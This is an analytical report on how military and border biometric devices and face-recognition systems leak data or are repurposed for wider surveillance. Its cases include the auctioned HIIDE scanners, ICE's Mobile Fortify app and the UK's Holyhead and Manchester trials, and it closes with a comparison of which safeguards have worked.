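American forces used handheld scanners in Afghanistan and Iraq to look for wanted people at checkpoints and to control which local workers could enter a base. The Taliban seized some of these devices when they took over Afghanistan in August 2021. The Intercept's *The Taliban Have Seized U.S. Military Biometrics Devices* relied on a special-operations official and three former military personnel, and could not establish how much of the biometric database the Taliban had obtained. Nobody has published a count of the people affected.

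The seized model was the HIIDE. The Pentagon had taken it out of service in 2015, according to the DoD Inspector General, but some units evidently remained in the country.

The news prompted members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to buy six used devices on an online auction site. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022), the club's own account, reports that one device held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people. Its storage was unencrypted, and a well-documented standard password opened it. It was last used, according to its records, in mid-2012, somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar. The devices also contained the names and biometric data of two American service members, although the inspectors later wrote that the data in their evaluation did not concern US citizens.

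These two losses are easy to confuse. The device with the 2,632 records had been out of use for nine years when Kabul fell. Nobody has shown how it reached the auction site, and the Taliban may never have had it.

Many of the 2,632 people in the database were known terrorists or wanted. Others appeared to have worked with the Americans or simply passed through a checkpoint, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Researchers find a military database with more than 2000 biometric data*. Being in the database could get this second group killed. In 2007, a member of the US military warned that a similar Iraqi database "becomes a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands".

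The club told the Pentagon, the German armed forces and the manufacturer. The Germans acknowledged receipt, the Pentagon referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer, by the club's account, did nothing. Two and a half months later the club was able to order another device. Gizmodo reported that a Pentagon spokesman later said he could not confirm the data were authentic and asked for the devices back.

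### What would have limited the loss

| Measure | Devices sold at auction | Devices seized by the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a secret login | Would probably have kept the buyers out | Would have worked on a locked device, unless the captors obtained the login |
| Remote erasure | No use on a device that never reconnects | Only if someone connected the device after its capture |
| Erasure after a set time without contact | Would have emptied the device on its next start | Would have shortened the danger |
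| A smaller gallery | Fewer people exposed | Fewer people exposed |
| Wiping before disposal | Would have removed the records | No effect |

Encryption gives the most protection, and the other measures partly depend on it. A captor can remove the storage from an unencrypted device and read it elsewhere, which prevents the device from erasing itself. Encryption fails if soldiers share a password or leave the device logged in.

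A gallery limited to the 200 people relevant to one patrol would have left out more than 2,400 of the people whose records the club found. But a small gallery makes a negative result less useful, because a soldier with no signal who gets no match knows only that the person is not in that device's gallery. The device could show only an instruction, such as "detain" or "call headquarters", and leave names and case histories on the central server. Anyone who captured it would still learn that the military was interested in a face, but not why.

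In July 2007, the Pentagon began requiring encryption for all unclassified data on mobile devices, except data it had approved for release. But in November 2023, the DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon's biometrics directive did not specify whether handheld scanners counted as mobile devices. At least two commands were still using unencrypted scanners.

The same evaluation found that units tracked the equipment properly. The Army could list 3,930 devices by unit and serial number. But nobody had to certify that people's data had been erased from a device before disposal, and the agency that handles surplus equipment had neither the authority nor the expertise to check.

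Officials promised new rules by the end of 2024. In a law passed that December, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to set an encryption standard, require wiping devices before disposal and keep records of it. The new rules had not appeared by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026). The August list in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still showed the 2016 directive, last changed in 2018. The Army's new regulation may contain an encryption rule, but the other services would need one too.

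### New scanners, the same problem

In May 2026 a military police battalion in North Dakota received the first of the Army's new field kits, which record faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. Biometric Update's *US Army begins fielding next-generation battlefield biometrics system* reports that soldiers tested the kits with and without a connection. When connected, the kits can search more than 13 million identities in ABIS. Special operations forces are getting a separate kit that records the same four kinds of data (Terrill, 2026, *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system*).

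A search that large needs more than face matching, because even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 13 false matches for each person who isn't in the database. Adding fingerprints or irises can rule out most of them. The Army has not released the new kit's error rates or thresholds.

Mistakes matter more in military use than at a passport gate, and someone wrongly put on a target list may never learn of the error. Between 2008 and 2017, the US military used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people and to refuse 92,000 entry to bases, according to government auditors cited by the Congressional Research Service. Those totals do not show how many identifications were wrong.

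Data about soldiers is also dangerous if an enemy obtains it. A former CIA deputy director has said that about 30 countries have surveillance systems that can automatically track foreign military personnel. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in September 2026 that unauthorised users had accessed files containing personal information about American service members. A thief who matched such files with photographs could load them into one of those systems.

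### Partners keep copies

Sharing biometric records with allies adds a risk that no device setting can remove, because each transfer creates another copy under another country's security and deletion rules. *DoD Biometrics*, the Department of Defense directive still in force, provides for storing bulk collections from foreign partners. It also keeps partners' identity information out of public view so that they will go on supplying it. The 2022 Army directive favoured the lowest appropriate classification for ABIS records because that makes sharing easier.

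Germany's armed forces supported the collection of biometrics in Afghanistan, and the Chaos Computer Club has asked whether they deleted their data and secured their own devices. Allies should agree on both points before they start collecting biometrics. Their agreement should state who must delete each record and by when, and who will tell the people concerned if a partner loses it.

McConvey (2026) reports in *Union Biometrics scores major military, financial sector deals* that South Korea's armed forces have also placed large orders for biometric equipment with a domestic supplier. Sales news like this shows demand for the equipment but is no substitute for published requirements.

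## How do border cameras come to be used for wider surveillance?

Border cameras come to be used for wider surveillance mainly because the agencies that own them find new uses for faces collected for one check, then rewrite their own rules to allow the extra searches. The defences in earlier sections do little to prevent this because no hacker is involved. In the United States, immigration agents now scan faces on city streets with an app that the border agency built. In Britain, a trial of cameras to spot deportees re-entering through one ferry port led within about a year to a joint police and immigration operation in central Manchester.

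### From a passport photograph to a search

British passport photographs are a simple example of function creep. People send them to the government because they want to travel. In staff guidance published in August, the Home Office (2026), Britain's interior ministry, calls the stored pictures the "Passport gallery". The department says it processes them to maintain a secure passport system and border security, and for "other purposes ancillary" to issuing and cancelling passports.

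*Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, by Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the civil-liberties group Liberty, reports that police also ran more than a thousand face searches of the passport database in two years. Officials had concluded that such searches were "not high risk" and had not asked the data-protection regulator for advice. Police searched their own database of custody photographs far more often, 252,798 times in one year, but passport holders include tens of millions of people whom the police have never arrested.

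Pictures from border checks can be used for wider surveillance only if they are searchable, someone has a device that can reach them, and the rules permit the search or fail to forbid it. A phone can now be that device. The rules often allow the search through loose wording, such as "ancillary" in the British guidance or "other lawful purposes" in the American regulation on photographing travellers.

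### Misuse by people with a password

Cybersecurity that keeps out unauthorized users does not stop an officer with a valid login from searching for someone without a legitimate reason. Crow's Nest's *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news, reports that a deputy in Illinois faces charges for allegedly using Flock, a commercial network of plate-reading cameras, to look up an ex-partner's number plate more than 400 times. The digest lists three police officers who used plate data to track an ex-partner.

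Encryption and a strong password would have made no difference in such a case. An alarm on bulk copying might have missed it too, because 400 searches spread over a year are little more than one a day. A useful alarm would go off when the same officer repeatedly searches for one person without a case number.

Even that alarm is useless when the agency itself approves the new kind of search, because the searches are then logged as authorised work by an authorised officer.

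### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people its agents meet. An agent points the phone at a face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) described the app as border technology put to a new use. CBP developed it, according to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) from the privacy group EPIC and its allies. The letter asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to stop ICE using face recognition in the field.

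Estimates differ on how many images the face-recognition app ICE uses can search. SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* takes its figure from the app's user manuals. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) takes its much larger figure from federal records. The two may count different sets of databases. SAN also reports that agents can search by holding the camera up to someone's fingers.

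Either number is far larger than the few hundred faces in the gallery for one flight. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 200 million images would return about 200 wrong faces. The app must therefore use a much stricter threshold or search only part of the collection, and a strict threshold is hard to meet with a blurred picture taken on a pavement.

At airports, CBP deletes a US citizen's photograph within 12 hours. According to EPIC (2025), a DHS privacy document indicates that Mobile Fortify keeps the data of everyone it scans, including citizens, for 15 years. The document also indicates that ICE does not let people opt out of the scan, although citizens can decline the camera at an airport boarding gate.

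CBP and the airport security agency check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. ICE can treat a match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it, according to CADE Project's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE's Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious*. That account comes from the app's opponents, but it describes a serious technical mistake, because a search of a large gallery returns somebody who looks similar, not necessarily the same person. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* calls the inability to verify identity a well-known limitation of the technology.

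### Wrong matches

The app misidentified one woman twice, according to a news report cited in *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a factsheet from the immigrant-rights legal group Just Futures Law. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*, a news summary, appears to describe the same case. An agent testified that he "didn't know" which result was correct. Agents detained her anyway because she spoke Spanish, was with people they suspected of being noncitizens, and was a "possible match".

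Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE's Mobile Fortify app* reports that the coalition's letter cited another case, in which ICE concluded that a US citizen could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity".

These cases do not establish an error rate. Illinois and Chicago say in a federal lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If one scan in a thousand produced a wrong name, agents would have misidentified about 100 people, and any they released on the spot might never learn of the mistake.

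### Minnesota and the people who watched

Early in 2026 DHS sent thousands of ICE and CBP agents to Minnesota for an operation called Metro Surge. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites a City of Minneapolis estimate that the operation led to 4,000 arrests and cost the community and city government $700 million. Those figures cover the whole operation, and nobody has published how many of the arrests depended on the face-recognition app.

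Agents who scan a stranger with the Mobile Fortify app do not know the person's immigration status beforehand, so they collect identifying information from citizens as well as foreigners. Agents in Minneapolis and Chicago also used the app on legal observers and peaceful protesters, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil-liberties group.

The records can also return to the border. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) reports that three people who had watched immigration operations sued DHS in July 2026. They say that the department illegally recorded them and revoked their membership of its trusted-traveller programmes, which speed up border checks. According to Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), court records in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's screening.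 Palantir supplies the case-management software. The three observers still have to prove that DHS used their data in this way.

Other lawsuits seek basic facts. Lawyers' Committee's *Mobile Fortify FOIA case* describes a civil-rights group's lawsuit under the freedom-of-information law. The group says the app can also capture location data.

Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE also planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face-scanning app that checks immigration status. Just Futures Law describes an earlier version for local police that withholds the scanned person's details and tells the officer either to release the person or to contact ICE. This makes it harder for officers to snoop, but each additional agency means more people are scanned.

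### The department's defence

DHS presents Mobile Fortify as a tool for identifying people during operations. According to an article quoted by beSpacific, DHS has tied the app's introduction to an order President Donald Trump issued when he took office that called for tougher action against people in the country illegally. The department's privacy office acknowledges that the app captures people who are "conceivably" citizens or permanent residents.

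The app could clear people without documents in the street instead of at a detention centre, since they may have no other quick way to prove who they are. But this only justifies scanning people whom agents have already lawfully stopped and deleting the picture once it has cleared them, not scanning a bystander at a protest or keeping a citizen's face for 15 years.

### Holyhead

The British trial began with a narrow purpose. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reported that Immigration Enforcement, a branch of the Home Office, would work with two police forces at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Dublin. The watchlist held people who had been deported and might try to return. The Home Office's first policy, *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*, called the project a "time‑limited" proof of concept at a UK port.

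| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First policy | A temporary trial at one port, for people under deportation orders |
| February 2026 | Second policy | "Port or ports", and people wanted on warrants for immigration crimes |
| 8 October 2026 | Version 2.3 | Administrative immigration work as well as crime |
| 4 November 2026 | Press reports of expansion plans | Transport hubs and public events, with visa overstayers as a possible target |
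| 25–26 November 2026 | First joint operation with police in a city | Piccadilly Gardens, Manchester |

The trials caught few people. The first scanned 2,038 faces on ten sailings over three days, using a watchlist of 1,942 people, and produced no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). By 27 November the list had grown to 4,867. A second three-day trial scanned 5,474 faces and led to two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route* puts the combined cost of the two November trials at £50,000. A third trial in February brought the total to three arrests in nine days, according to Harkness's *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (2026).

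A low number of arrests may mean that few deportees travel by that route, that the cameras deter them, or that the cameras miss them. Nobody can tell which from the arrest figures, because nobody knows how many listed people walked past the cameras.

At the same threshold, a longer watchlist produces more false alerts. The two November trials made roughly 30 million comparisons, so if one of the two alerts was false, the false match rate would be about one in 30 million. At that rate, in the earlier example of 40,000 people passing a watchlist camera, a list of 4,867 would give about six false alerts a day. A list of 100,000, which might result from adding overstayers, would give about 130. One alert is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Officials could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but they would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

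### The October 2026 rules

*UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the October policy covers watchlists, accuracy thresholds and cooperation with the police. According to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the policy's main safeguards require officials to give a specific justification for a deployment and restrict who goes on the watchlist, and they bar officers from acting on an automated alert alone. The Dispute Index points out that these written requirements do not establish what happens in practice.

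The match threshold at Holyhead was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some police systems use 0.6, according to the parliamentary research office POST. Holyhead's threshold is stricter only if both systems use the same matching program, because different programs score the same pair of faces differently. When a face matches nobody, the Holyhead system immediately and permanently deletes all data on that face, according to the Home Office's equality assessment, *EIA Facial Recognition*.

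The move from crime to administration also changed which law applies. Processing for law enforcement falls under Part 3 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, while administrative processing falls under the general data protection rules and Part 2. No British statute deals specifically with live face recognition. *IE LFR Legal Mandate* (2026), the Home Office's statement of its legal basis, relies on general laws such as the Immigration Act 1971, which was passed decades before the technology existed.

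### The November plans and the Manchester operation

Liberty Investigates published the expansion plans on 4 November. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reports that future operations could take place at transport hubs and large events, including places with "heightened community sensitivity", a phrase the department declined to explain. The documents described a possible future use in which watchlists would include people who had overstayed a visa or entered without permission, which the authorities usually treat as civil matters.

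Harkness found that by the next day the documents had disappeared from the government's website. The Home Office published a new policy on 18 November and went to Manchester a week later.

Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) describes the first day from the viewpoint of campaigners who were there to help people being stopped. They counted two police camera vans, 10 to 15 police officers and 8 to 10 immigration officers. They saw several police stops and some arrests, but no immigration arrests. Officers once stopped the wrong person before finding somebody else in a similar black puffer jacket.

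This last mistake may have had nothing to do with the software. After an alert that a listed person has just walked past, officers have to find that person in a crowd. Forbidding officers to act on an alert alone doesn't help if their own check goes wrong.

The Home Office's signs stood beside the vans. The campaigners estimated that the cameras could recognise faces from at least 50 metres away, so people could be scanned before they could read the signs. The signs also said officers were looking for people "attempting to enter the UK" in breach of a deportation order, which describes checks at a ferry port better than checks in a city square.

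### The arguments of the Home Office and Liberty

The Home Office says that live face recognition helps to protect the public and reduce serious crime. It also argues that using cameras to find people causes less disruption than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. When Liberty Investigates published its report, the Home Office said it was still "considering further trials".

The evidence for facial recognition is better for policing in general than for immigration. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, some for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but the announcement gives no comparison with similar areas, so other causes may explain some of the fall.

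According to the same announcement, police at the Notting Hill Carnival used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were on a list but had apparently done nothing new. The campaigners in Manchester reported the same pattern with people on bail or released on licence. Once police can put people on a watchlist to check up on them, the list is no longer limited to people they want to arrest.

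In its reply to the government's consultation, the campaign group Liberty called for live face recognition to be banned by default, with exceptions only for serious need and with independent authorisation, as in the EU's AI Act. It also asked for the law to cover searches of stored pictures and scans made with officers' handheld devices. Another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, told Computer Weekly that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is different in kind from looking for criminals.

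The government chose another route on 4 November. It plans a law allowing police to use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will also cover "other public bodies". Liberty wants somebody outside the agency to approve a deployment before it starts, while the government's watchdog would mostly act after a breach.

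### Iran and the border towers

In Iran, wider surveillance is the cameras' official purpose. Police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras in public places to identify women not wearing the compulsory headscarf and warn them by text message. Face recognition in Tehran's subway serves the same purpose.

Limiting a camera to its stated purpose does not protect people if that purpose is repressive. A camera that looks for fugitives needs a gallery of their faces, but to identify any woman who takes off her headscarf, the state needs the faces of ordinary women. It has these if it issues identity cards with photographs. A gallery that a government built to stop identity fraud would work equally well.

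Along the US–Mexico border, CBP's surveillance towers use cameras and radar to detect and follow people at long range. They mostly track movement, which does not require identifying anyone. Travellers at an inspection booth can see the camera, and US citizens can decline to be photographed, but people who live or walk within range of a tower get no notice and cannot refuse. In July 2025 Congress directed about $6 billion to CBP technology, including more border surveillance, according to Gurmu and colleagues.

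### Who suffers from the errors

NIST has found higher error rates for women and people of colour, as the coalition pointed out in its letter to DHS. The DHS airport tests described earlier showed small gaps, but those travellers were cooperating in controlled conditions. Gurmu and colleagues also argue that face recognition has historically been less accurate on darker faces, but the 2018 study they cite tested programs that guess a person's sex rather than match faces, so NIST's tests are better evidence.

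How often officers scan each group may affect the number of wrong matches more than the software does. Suppose officers scan 10,000 people from one group and 2,000 from another of the same size, with false match rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 respectively. The first group gets ten wrong matches and the second gets one. If engineers cut the first group's rate to one in 2,000, it would still get five wrong matches, because officers scan its members five times as often.

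The Home Office says that from 2027 police will be able to adopt a new program for searching stored pictures, and that independent tests found the program free of bias. In December 2025 it published reports on bias in the programs then in use. Biometric Update found these reports among a large batch of documents (*UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*).

Better face matching cannot correct errors in the records behind a watchlist. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to past errors in electronic visas and warns that the same databases could put the wrong people on watchlists. An officer could then stop someone who has done nothing wrong, even though the camera identified them correctly. In Manchester, campaigners saw police apparently relying on outdated bail conditions. A list of overstayers would be especially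 prone to errors, because one unrecorded exit can make a lawful visitor look like an overstayer, as has happened with the EU's border system.

### Which safeguards have worked

| Safeguard | Current state | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Departmental policy in the US and Britain, law in the EU | The US and British departments loosened their own limits |
| Warrant or independent approval | EU law requires prior authorisation for live police searches; Liberty wants the same in Britain | No example among the American and British cases |
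| Access logs that outsiders read | Patchy | Yes, against individual officers, after the misuse |
| Deletion | Immediate in Britain when there is no match; 15 years for Mobile Fortify | Poorly, in the case of British custody photographs |
| No reliance on a match alone | Written into British immigration policy; ICE reportedly does the opposite | No published checks |
| Public registers | The Home Office publishes results of deployments | Partly |

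Purpose limits are easier to loosen when they are set by department policy than by statute. According to The Biggish, DHS approved Mobile Fortify in May 2025 by dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. The Home Office widened its own policy at least twice in a year. Neither department had to ask its legislature first. The difficulty of changing a statute is the best argument for the planned British law, provided that the law names the permitted purposes and covers immigration officers.

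Warrants would suit some uses of face recognition better than others. A judge can approve a search for one suspect in stored photographs. But nobody can get a warrant for each of the thousands of people who walk past a camera van, so approval for live scanning has to cover the place, the hours and the watchlist. According to EPIC, ICE agents can scan anyone they meet.

Access logs have led to the clearest enforcement, since someone evidently used them to count the Illinois deputy's searches. A sheriff's office in the state also suspended its use of Flock after a former deputy's indictment. But the log did not prevent the first 400 searches. An outside reviewer with the power to suspend accounts might have stopped them if the software had flagged repeated searches for one person.

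Promises to delete face data are hard to check. Liberty Investigates reports that the British police database contains millions of unlawfully kept custody photographs of people who were never charged or convicted. Police nearly doubled their searches of that database in a year. An auditor should test the Home Office's promise to delete unmatched faces in the way described earlier, by enrolling a known face and later trying to find it.

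If agents may not rely on a face match alone, they need a second, independent piece of evidence. With the woman whom the app misidentified, agents supplemented a doubtful match with the language she spoke and the people she was with, neither of which identified her. A fingerprint or an identity document would have been an independent check.

Public registers let outsiders see how a system grows. Outsiders could work out from the Home Office's deployment records that the watchlist at Holyhead more than doubled in about two weeks. The department's policy documents disappeared a day after the press reported on them, so a register needs an owner outside the agency and an archive of old versions. In the United States, outsiders built their own register, the Atlas of Surveillance. It records police technology in more than 6,000 jurisdictions, according to Crow's Nest, and can help residents put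 pressure on elected officials. In Scottsdale, Arizona, the city council voted 5–2 to regulate its plate readers.
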